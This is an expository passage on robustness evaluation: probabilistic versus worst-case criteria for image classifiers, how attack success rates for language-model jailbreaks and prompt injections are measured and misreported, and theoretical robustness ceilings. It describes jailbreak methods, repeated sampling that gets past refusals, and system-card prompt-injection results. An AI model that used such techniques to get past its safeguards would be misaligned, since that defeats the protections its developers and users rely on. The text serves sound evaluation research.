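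Mu and Lim use this to calculate a guaranteed minimum. They test whether each image's failure rate is below a chosen limit, count any image that doesn't pass as failing every time, and adjust for errors in the tests. A stricter limit can raise the minimum, so developers have less reason to choose a lax one.

Mu and Lim applied the method to six classifiers for handwritten digits and six for CIFAR-10, using 10,000 test images for each. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, a classifier trained to reduce CVaR had the highest guaranteed minimum, at just over 90.6%. The next best, an adversarially trained classifier, had slightly more than 80%. A classifier trained for certificates was among the lowest, even when they combined its certificates with random tests.

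Tower robustness pools everything into one average, so it doesn't show whether failures are spread across all pictures or concentrated in a few. A classifier scores 99% if it misclassifies every picture under 1% of alterations, or if it misclassifies one picture in a hundred under all alterations and the others under none. In a clinic, the second classifier would give some patients a wrong answer however often someone retook the photograph.

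The number of different pictures also limits what a test can establish. If one picture in 10,000 fails under every alteration, a random test set of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such picture. In that case, testing millions more alterations of the same pictures wouldn't reveal the problem. By the $3/n$ rule, establishing a one-in-a-million limit on tower failures would take about three million independently chosen pictures, though one alteration of each would be enough.

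### What happens with real classifiers

The mole photograph is an invented example, but the two criteria also give different results for ordinary classifiers. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models. The table gives some of their results for CIFAR-10. The random changes were at most 0.03 per colour value, close to 8/255.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Under AutoAttack | Correct under random changes, on average | Pictures with at most 1% failures |
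|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 89.82% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 94.90% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 98.01% |

The ordinary classifier resists almost 98% of random changes but no determined attacks. Training with random noise improves its results under random changes but not under AutoAttack. Adversarial training improves both, which is why the study describes probabilistic robustness as coming "for free" with it.

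That description leaves out the loss of ordinary accuracy. The last two columns cover only pictures that the classifier labelled correctly before any change, and adversarial training reduced their number. Multiplying the average by the share of correctly labelled pictures puts the ordinary classifier ahead, at about 92.6% against 83.5% for the adversarially trained one. These are rough estimates of tower robustness, because the classifier sometimes labels a picture correctly only after noise is added.

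In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) tried to improve probabilistic robustness directly by giving the most damaging examples less influence in adversarial training. They compared their method with standard adversarial training on two networks and two image datasets. The table shows the results for the smaller network on CIFAR-10 and the larger one on CIFAR-100, both with the largest random changes they tested.

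| Pictures | Training | Unaltered pictures | Under a PGD attack | Correct under large random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard adversarial | 82.00% | 45.80% | 77.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | Modified | 82.44% | 32.53% | 80.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard adversarial | 49.55% | 24.04% | 58.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | Modified | 49.95% | 17.26% | 67.12% |

On CIFAR-10, the modified method gained less than four points under random changes and lost more than 13 under attack. That would be a poor trade for a system with real attackers, although the study describes the loss as "nominal". With smaller random changes, the gain was only 0.27 points.

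### Attackers search

The main objection to probabilistic criteria is that attackers don't choose alterations at random. Even if only one alteration in a million causes an error, an attacker with the right method may find one in a few steps.

A simplified classifier shows how large the difference can be. Suppose it takes the 3,072 colour values in a picture, multiplies each by 1 or −1, adds them up, and changes its answer if the total moves too far in one direction. With a budget of ε per value, random changes mostly cancel out. The total moves by a typical amount (one standard deviation) of

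$$\varepsilon\sqrt{3072/3}=32\,\varepsilon$$

Only about one random alteration in a million moves the total by more than 152ε in the harmful direction. An attacker who knows which way to push each value can move it by 3,072ε. If errors begin at 152ε, a random test fails about once in a million tries, while the attacker needs only 5% of the budget. For a budget of 8/255, that means changing each value by less than half of the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

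Real networks are more complicated, but the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier shows the same effect: its accuracy is 97.64% under random changes and 0.0% under AutoAttack. A low share of failures under random changes is therefore very weak evidence that a model is secure against someone who has a copy of it.

A different choice of distribution can narrow the gap between the probabilistic and worst-case criteria. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) replaces the fixed distribution of alterations with one optimised to give a more conservative result. The result depends on which distributions are allowed, because if the optimiser could put all the weight on harmful alterations, the criterion would become the worst-case one.

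### Weak attackers and no attackers

Someone might reply that many attackers can't search well. A person who can submit only a few pictures, and sees only the final label, may have to guess. If each guess is an independent random draw, the chance of at least one success in $q$ attempts is

$$1-(1-v)^q$$

For the mole photograph, an attacker has a 0.1% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts and would need about 693,000 attempts for a 50% chance. Limiting the number of attempts would therefore offer real protection.

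This reply depends on the attacker learning nothing from earlier attempts, which is often false. Square Attack, for example, uses only the classifier's scores, but it keeps the changes that help and builds on them. An attacker may also develop an alteration on a similar model and need only one attempt on the real one. Even if attackers guess at random and only one guess in a million works, a million people with ten guesses each would together expect about ten successes. Developers who rely on a query limit should therefore test real attacks under the same limit, since they can't predict what a limited attacker will achieve from the failure share alone.

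The case for probabilistic criteria is much stronger when nobody is attacking. Zhao argues that worst-case tests are then often unnecessary, and that it is enough to keep the risk of failure below an acceptable level. He links worst-case robustness to security, and probabilistic robustness to safety and reliability, which engineers already measure as rates of failure. If one alteration in a million to the mole photograph causes an error, and no attacker is searching for it, an engineer can reasonably treat that failure as rare.

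The distribution of alterations then has to resemble what the system will encounter in use. Uniform noise on every colour value is convenient, but it doesn't represent the blur that occurs when a camera is out of focus or a patient moves. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) tested classifiers for images of bowel tissue with natural changes such as blur and altered brightness. One classifier had 90.68% accuracy on unaltered images, but its probabilistic robustness was 66.03% when images were out of focus and 40.20% with motion blur. A larger network was more accurate on unaltered images, but its probabilistic robustness with motion blur was only slightly higher, at 40.74%.

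A probabilistic criterion isn't necessarily lenient. The study adapted its image changes from general image tests, so its results don't show how often hospital images are as blurred as the ones tested. A hospital would need that frequency to estimate the number of wrong answers from the scores.

The mole clinic could use both kinds of criterion. For an attacker who has a copy of the model and can edit the image file, it should keep the rule that a photograph fails if any alteration is harmful. For changes in light and focus, it could set a tolerance and test random variations based on its own cameras. The clinic should keep these requirements separate and report a result for each, because a good score on the second would otherwise hide a bad score on the first.

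## Attack success rates for language models

The mole specification limits the attacker to changing each colour value by at most 2/255. A chatbot specification can't include an equivalent limit, because there is no agreed way to measure how different two texts are. Adding "not" barely alters the wording of a sentence but reverses its meaning, while a complete paraphrase may keep the meaning intact.

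Whether an attack succeeds also depends partly on chance. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The same request can therefore get a refusal on one attempt and a full answer on the next. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens.

Whether an attack on a chatbot succeeds is also a matter of judgement. Someone has to read the answer and decide whether it amounts to prohibited help, whereas a biopsy settles whether a mole is malignant.

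Testers therefore usually report an attack success rate. This is usually the share of goals that a judge counts as met, although the name suggests the share of attacks that work. A tester may make hundreds of attempts at a single goal, such as obtaining instructions for a phishing website.

### What the rate is meant to estimate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare attack success rates with the results of clinical trials. Suppose 65% of patients in a trial survive for three years on a new drug, compared with 40% on the old one. Doctors use these figures to estimate survival rates in a wider population that includes future patients, and the rate in that population is the estimand. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on the other would be a mistake, however many patients took part, because the estimands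 differ. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that studies of language models often make this kind of mistake.

They propose that testers write down a probabilistic threat model before measuring anything. It has three parts:

- **Success criteria:** a rule $s$ that determines whether an answer to a given request really is a success for the attacker.
- **Goal distribution:** the population of harmful requests that the result should apply to, written $\mathcal{D}$.
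- **Conditions:** the attacker's resources, information and constraints, such as whether the attacker can practise on the target itself.

A test approximates the goal distribution with a finite list of requests, and the success criteria with a judge. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for certain phrases, or another language model.

A precise threat model isn't necessarily useful. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a tester could define a harmful answer as one containing the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply that rule consistently, but the results would reveal nothing about safety.

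### One attempt or 392

Huang and colleagues introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation and compared it with an older attack, GCG, on Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective.

The two figures estimate different quantities. Huang and colleagues generated one answer per goal for GCG but 392 per goal for Generation Exploitation, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring program then chose the most promising of the 392, and the judge assessed only that one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this procedure gives only slightly lower success rates than counting a goal as met if any of the answers succeeds.

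The earlier formula for random guesses at the mole photograph applies here too. If each attempt at a goal has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is

$$1-0.99^{392}\approx 0.98$$

An attack that almost always fails on a single attempt can therefore score 98% under the rule used for Generation Exploitation. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but we can't conclude that by comparing 0.89 with 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also giving GCG 392 attempts, using the intermediate versions it produces as it runs.

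Researchers often label such results "top-1", but they use the label for different estimands, so the ambiguity remains. The table lists four estimands from published work.

| Estimand | What the rate measures |
|---|---|
| One attempt | The share of goals met by a single attempt |
| Any of K attempts | The share of goals met at least once in K attempts |
| Best single attack, new goals | The success rate of the attack that does best across all goals, measured on goals not used to develop it |
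| Best single attack, same goals | The same, but measured on the goals used to develop it |

The last of these tends to flatter the attack, because the tester selects the winner using the same goals that determine its score.

How many attempts an evaluation should allow depends on the threat. If an email assistant reads each message once, the single-attempt success rate is a reasonable guide to how often a malicious message will mislead it. A chatbot user can keep trying, so the success rate over many attempts matters more.

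### The same average with different risks

Goals differ in difficulty, so a rate for $K$ attempts has to average over them. If goal $g$ has a chance $p_g$ of success per attempt, the estimand is

$$\alpha_K=\mathbb{E}_{g\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[1-(1-p_g)^K\big]$$

Suppose one model always complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests and never with the other 80. Another has a 20% chance of complying with any of the 100 on each attempt. With one attempt per request, both have a success rate of 20%. With 49, the rate is still 20% for the first model but almost 100% for the second.

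Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in real models. They repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment on two Llama 2 models with the original 100 requests, taking 49 answers per request under each setting. The success rate for one attempt stayed near 0.2 for most settings and changed only at the highest temperatures, while the rate for any of 49 attempts climbed as the temperature rose. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from practically no chance to a small one, which becomes a large chance over 49 attempts. The settings that Huang and colleagues had reported as making models more vulnerable mostly increased the chance that repeated attempts would succeed at least once.

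Repetition is therefore a baseline that any new attack should beat. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks on eight models, counting a goal as met if any of roughly 50 attempts worked. For comparison, they also submitted each plain request, but only once. Chouldechova and colleagues later submitted the same 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a high temperature, and reached a success rate of 0.83. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 0.88 on that model, with a margin of 0.04. The judges weren't identical, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. But most of the attacks scored below 0.6 with about 50 attempts, which suggests they were less effective than repeating the plain request.

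### Requests that aren't harmful

In Chu and colleagues' study, a single plain request succeeded surprisingly often, from 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B to 52% on Vicuna 7B. In some categories, including adult content, the rate was between 80% and 94%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that some labeled "harmful" were not, so the high rates don't necessarily mean that the models were very unsafe. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how the subscription model of adult websites works. Answering these wouldn't violate any reasonable reading of the companies' policies.

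They also checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one request would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many asked whether the model *could* do something, such as help build an AI system for political lobbying, so a judge might count an attack as successful because the model said yes. Chu and colleagues had reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite an explicit ban, but given these requests, that figure is poor evidence that the ban failed.

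Attack success rates can also mislead when compared between categories. If the requests about crime are blunter than those about hate speech, a model may refuse more of the crime requests without being any safer on crime. Chouldechova and colleagues think the comparison makes sense when both sets of requests come from what users actually ask, because the rates then describe how often each kind of failure occurs in use.

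### When the judge is wrong

Suppose the requests are sound and the number of attempts is the same for every system. The judge can still distort the comparison. Let α be the true success rate for one attempt. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected result of the test is

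$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR})=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 0.5. The judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
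| System B | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

System B looks much less safe than system A, although they are equally safe. Testing more requests wouldn't correct this, because the results would only get closer to 0.46 and 0.60. Reporting that the judge is 80% accurate wouldn't reveal the problem either.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates for each system can work backwards:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

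This gives 0.30/0.60, or 0.5, for both. To use the formula, the tester needs people to label a sample of answers from every system, and from every attack if the judge's errors depend on the attack. The formula fails when TPR and FPR are equal, because the judge then flags failures as often as real successes.

Judges probably treat systems differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often misclassified a harmless kind of answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. They also scored one attack with two judges, and which model looked safer depended on the judge. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

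Repeated attempts make false positives worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals as successful attacks and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 392 answers for about 98% of goals, even if the model never complies.

### Checking judges against people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how often automated judges make such mistakes. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and used five attack methods on four open models with between one billion and 32 billion weights. They screened the answers with an automated judge called StrongREJECT. Of the answers it flagged as harmful, 6,642 were then labelled by people, 2,370 by the researchers themselves and the rest by hired labellers. The labels ran from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. When they reviewed 90 of the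 hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless decisions.

People rated 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 78% of the answers StrongREJECT flagged in the sample were false positives. The paper reverses the percentages, giving about 78% as harmful, and calls the split "relatively balanced". But it also reports fewer answers at each step up the scale, which fits the counts.

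The researchers then gave four other judges a set of 2,746 answers, half of which people had labeled harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judge supplied with HarmBench was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of the time on those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold for calling an answer harmful didn't solve the problem. For another judge, JailJudge, the researchers calculated the chance that it would score a random harmful answer above a random harmless one. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, this ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, while guessing would give 0.5.

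Combining judges helped little. On several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. Average accuracy rose to 70% when the researchers kept only the 41 kinds of request that judges assessed most accurately. Some of that gain probably comes from using the same accuracy scores to choose the kinds of request and to measure the improvement.

These errors can change which attack looks strongest. The researchers corrected each success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its flagged answers that people confirmed. In one comparison, an attack called Best-of-N, which may make up to 10,000 attempts per goal, had the highest rate before the correction and the lowest after it. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first, because one flagged answer is weak evidence that the model complied.

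The title overstates how bad the judges are in general. One judge had already flagged every answer in the study, so the sample left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. Judges would probably be much more accurate across all of a model's answers. The hard cases still matter most here, because an attack success rate is calculated from the answers a judge flags.

The design also can't show how many real successes StrongREJECT missed, since nobody labelled the answers it classified as safe. Multiplying by precision corrects for false positives but not for missed successes, so the corrected rate may be too low.

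The labelling rule also affects the results. The labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. A tester who counted only answers that could cause real damage might find fewer successes, and would need to measure the judges' errors again under that definition.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish attack success rates in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives several kinds of rate for a model released in September 2026. It reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injection attacks, which reach a model through material such as web pages, averaged over queries, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, try 1,810 attacks taken from Gray Swan's contests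 earlier in the year.

According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down results by setting, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. The table presents the two companies' prompt-injection results in the same format.

| Model and test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average per query | 3.77% |
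| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

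Astra improved on its predecessor in both tests, but the table can't be used to rank Astra against Claude because the attacks, settings and numbers of attempts differ. Astra's two rates, 0.21% and 8.5%, don't contradict each other, since they come from different attacks and different ways of counting.

The Claude results also show why a reader can't calculate the success rate for many attempts from the rate for one. If every scenario had the same 17.8% chance per attempt, the attacker would reach 79% after eight attempts. The actual rate was 78.6% after 200. Attacks probably succeeded almost immediately in some scenarios and much later or never in others, so evaluators have to measure the success rate over repeated attempts.

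Identical figures can also have different meanings. In a separate account of its safeguards, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% not refused matches the Gray Swan figure, but the Gray Swan figure allows 15 attempts per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of the 15 would succeed 74% of the time.

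OpenAI is fairly clear about how it counts attempts. In its multi-turn jailbreak tests, a model passes at a budget of $n$ attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all $n$. This is the any-of-$K$ rule, scored for the defender instead of the attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that OpenAI's prompt-injection percentages describe attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

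The cards also describe the attackers, in varying detail. OpenAI's own prompt-injection tests use GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and Astra's training used the same approach, so the score of 99.79% may partly reflect training against similar attacks. This is less of a concern for the jailbreak tests, because half the prompts in the fixed sets came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, and the attackers in the longer conversations could adapt to the model's answers. Gray Swan's attacks came from contests held months before Astra's release, so they don't show what an attacker who studied Astra could do. Anthropic says its prompt-injection tests include adaptive attackers, outside testers and a live bug bounty, which pays people for successful attacks.

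Some statements give a model's rank but not how often attacks on it succeeded. In the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic describes the model's result on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark as the best yet seen.

A system card also has to identify which system was tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with different levels of safeguards, so an attack success rate for one may not apply to the other. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the public product's safeguards, while the Gray Swan test used a version with safeguards on. Even a rate for the complete product can mislead. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (*0%, 45%, or 99%*, 2026) found that a filter in front of a model produced anywhere from 0% to 99% of the refusals credited to it, depending on test conditions that a results table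 wouldn't show.

OpenAI's robustness chapter compares Astra with earlier models and calls it the most robust so far, but sets no pass mark. Elsewhere, the card says that tests without safeguards help ensure that the model's behaviour "meets our safety bar", but gives no number for that bar. Although 8.5% is much better than 27.0%, readers can't tell whether OpenAI would have released the model at 15%.

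## The highest robustness that theory allows

A specification can set an error limit that no classifier can meet. The mole specification, for example, allows at most 2% of photographs to fail, but it does not show that this is achievable. If an attacker can make a photograph of a harmless mole identical to one of a malignant mole, no classifier can label both correctly.

### Two classes that overlap under attack

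Suppose eight photographs differ only in how dark the mole is, on a scale from 1 to 8. The moles at 1 to 4 are harmless and those at 5 to 8 are malignant. A classifier that labels moles darker than 4.5 as malignant gets all eight right.

Suppose an attacker can change the darkness by up to 1. The attacker can turn both the harmless 3 and the malignant 5 into a 4. The classifier gives every 4 the same label, so it must get at least one of those two photographs wrong. The harmless 4 and the malignant 6 can likewise both become a 5. At least two of the eight photographs must therefore fail, so robust accuracy can't exceed 75%. The threshold at 4.5 achieves this maximum.

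| Budget | Pairs the attacker can make identical, using each photograph once | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 87.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 50% |

This ceiling exists because robust accuracy holds the classifier to the original label. Under the error-region definition, the ceiling is always 100%.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, extend the pairing argument to any two equally common classes. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Here, each input in one class gets a partner in the other. A pair costs 0 if the attacker can make its members identical and 1 if not. If $C$ is the lowest possible average cost, then

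$$\text{lowest possible error}=\frac{1-C}{2}$$

With a budget of 1, two of the four pairs of photographs have a cost of 0 and two have a cost of 1, so $C$ is 0.5 and the lowest possible error is 25%, as before.

The theorem covers every kind of classifier and almost any data, but it requires the full distribution of each class, which nobody has for real pictures. Bhagoji and colleagues instead used samples of 2,000 training pictures from each class, such as cats and horses in CIFAR-10. Under an L∞ limit, the two classes were so far apart that the bounds were uninformative. Under an L2 limit, adversarially trained classifiers made more errors than the minimum, and the gap grew with the budget. On CIFAR-10, training stopped working at a budget of 1.5, even though the cats and horses were better separated than the handwritten digits, so a training method's failure is poor evidence that a task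 is impossible.

A bound from a sample can also be too optimistic. Four thousand pictures are a tiny fraction of all possible pictures of cats and horses, and two pictures outside the sample may be much closer together than any two inside it. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends bounds of this type to more than two classes, but this doesn't solve the sampling problem.

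### A ceiling from ambiguous pictures

Some pictures cannot be labeled with certainty. For example, a small photograph that seems to show a cat may show the back of a dog. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on unaltered inputs, given this ambiguity.

In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun argue that requiring robustness raises the minimum error, because inputs close to an ambiguous region become unreliable too. Under their strictest definition, an input counts as robust only if its label is certain. With two classes, the share of inputs that fail this test is at least twice the Bayes error.

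They calculate the ceiling by estimating how the inputs in each class are distributed, blurring that distribution over the perturbation set, and counting inputs near the resulting class boundaries as failures. On Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents whose distribution has a known formula, the ceiling was 85.72%, and a classifier trained for certified robustness reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 2/255, the ceiling was 67.49%, compared with 62.84% for the best certified result at the time.

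The CIFAR-10 ceiling is much less reliable than the one for Moons. Zhang and Sun had to estimate the distribution by placing a smooth bump around each known picture and adding up the bumps. With 3,072 colour values per picture, the overlap between classes depends heavily on how wide the bumps are.

There is also evidence that the 67.49% ceiling at 2/255 is too low. RobustBench's leading model keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack at 8/255, and its robust accuracy at 2/255 can't be lower. If the ceiling were correct, the known attacks would have to be missing failures on more than 6% of the test images. That is possible, since the 73.71% was measured with those attacks, not proven. A certified accuracy above 67.49% at 2/255 would refute the ceiling, and the best network in the 2026 verification competition had already reached 66.04%.

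Theory allows higher robust accuracy under a probabilistic criterion. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) finds that the limit resembles the worst-case limit for a much smaller perturbation set. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* gives an example with two bell-shaped classes, in which the gap between the best robust accuracy and the best ordinary accuracy shrinks towards zero as the number of input values grows, provided the criterion tolerates any fixed share of failures above zero. If it tolerates none, the gap remains. The clinic's requirement for changes in light and focus is therefore less likely to be impossible to meet than its requirement for attackers.

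### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

A separate dispute concerns whether a classifier must give up ordinary accuracy to become robust. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task where it must. Each input has a label of +1 or −1 and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature, always +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time.
- Many weak features vary widely but lean slightly towards the label.

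If each of 10,000 weak features leans toward the correct label by 0.03 on average, a single one is almost useless for prediction, but the average of all of them gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can make every weak feature lean toward the wrong label while barely affecting the strong one.

After this attack, the strong feature usually points to the right label and the weak ones to the wrong label. Unaltered inputs show the same disagreement 5% of the time, but in those cases the weak features are right. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can get at most a fifth of those cases wrong, so it must usually trust the weak features when the two kinds disagree. Under attack, that policy gives the right answer for at most a fifth of the other 95%, or 19% of inputs. The general result is

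$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where $p$ is the reliability of the strong feature and $\delta$ is the ordinary error rate. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack. More data can't remove the conflict, because it is part of the task.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that standard image collections don't resemble this task. They measured the L∞ distance from each test picture to the nearest training picture of another class. The table gives the smallest distance in each collection, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

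| Collection | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 |

An attacker can make two pictures identical only if the distance between them is at most twice the budget, and every distance in the table is larger than that. Yang and colleagues prove that a perfect classifier exists in this case. Suppose any two pictures from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and the classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. A picture moved by less than $r$ is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so its label can't change.

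Both proofs are correct, and they are compatible. Tsipras and colleagues show that the conflict is unavoidable for some tasks, while Yang and colleagues show that the pictures in four collections don't force it. The theorem from Yang and colleagues would apply to future pictures only if the classes were separated everywhere, which they acknowledge their measurements don't establish. Pictures from different classes may sometimes be very close together, but too rarely to appear in a test set.

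Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the main obstacle to robustness on CIFAR-10 was how networks learned. An adversarially trained network resisted attacks on about 93% of its training pictures but only 43.51% of test pictures. When they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to a variant of adversarial training called TRADES, robust accuracy rose from 48.58% to 52.32% and ordinary accuracy rose slightly. The 2024 RobustBench leader has since come within about one percentage point of its undefended classifier's accuracy on unaltered pictures, so most of the accuracy that earlier robust networks lost on this benchmark was due to their training methods.

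Recent theory supports a similar distinction. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove that, for classifiers flexible enough to draw any boundary between two classes, the boundary of the best robust classifier stays within a distance of order ε or √ε of the best ordinary one, depending on how smooth the ordinary boundary is. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) shows that, for a certain range of budgets, no method can achieve the best guaranteed rate of improvement with more data for both ordinary and robust accuracy. Ordinary and robust accuracy can therefore conflict when data is limited, even if the conflict would be small with unlimited data.

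### Finding the classifier

The existence of a robust classifier doesn't mean that anyone can find it. Robust learning may need more examples, more computation or both.

For some tasks, robust prediction needs much more data than ordinary prediction. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies models that learn a task from labelled examples in their input. To get within a fixed distance of the best possible error, a model needs one example for ordinary prediction but a number proportional to $\sqrt{d}$ for robust prediction, where $d$ is the number of input values. For a picture with 3,072 values, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55.

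Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, nevertheless prove that robustness requires no extra data in the worst case, apart from a constant factor. They measure the complexity of a family of classifiers by its VC dimension $D$, the largest number of inputs to which the family can assign every possible combination of labels. If some classifier in the family is perfectly robust, the number of examples needed is of order

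$$\frac{D+\log(1/\delta)}{\tau}$$

where τ is the acceptable robust error and δ is the acceptable chance of missing it. Ordinary learning has the same formula. The two results are compatible because the formula covers the hardest distribution of data, for which even ordinary learning needs many examples. On an easy distribution, ordinary learning may need far fewer while robust learning still needs many.

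Their method trains a robust classifier on each of many random subsets of the data and takes a majority vote, because a single classifier from the family isn't always enough, even with unlimited data. Each classifier is right under every permitted change to the examples in its own subset, so it can fail only on examples its subset left out. The vote can't fail on many examples, because a huge number of subsets would have to leave out exactly those examples, and too few do.

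Reducing the data needed increases the computation needed. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, independently proved a similar result. He also showed that, for some families, any method built on robust training needs at least $2^{D+1}-1$ training runs, however much data it has. With a VC dimension of 20, that is about two million runs. Many common families need far fewer. The theory also assumes that each run finds the best robust classifier for its data, which adversarial training only approximates. Bhagoji and colleagues cite a result by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, who found tasks that no efficient algorithm of a broad type can learn robustly.

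### Tolerating an uncertain budget

A developer rarely knows the perturbation set exactly. Few clinics could explain why they chose 2/255 instead of 2.2/255. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, use this uncertainty to make learning easier. They test the learned classifier with a budget of $r$ but compare it with the best classifier in the family at a slightly larger budget:

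$$\text{error at }r\;\le\;\text{best error at }(1+\gamma)r\;+\;\tau$$

With a tolerance γ of 0.1, a clinic that tests at 2/255 would compare its classifier with the best one at 2.2/255.

When a perfectly robust classifier exists at the larger budget, the method needs only one robust training run. The developer trains at the larger budget, then labels each new input by the majority answer in a small region around it. Tolerance was originally attractive because it greatly reduced the number of examples required. The 2026 results achieve the same or a greater reduction without tolerance, but the tolerant method still has the advantage of being simpler.

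Tolerance can also weaken the guarantee considerably. In the example with eight photographs, a perfect classifier exists for a budget of 0.49. With a tolerance of 0.1, the guarantee is relative to the best classifier for a budget of about 0.54, which has a robust accuracy of only 87.5%. When a small change in budget changes the ceiling this much, a specification should state results for several budgets.

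### People and larger models

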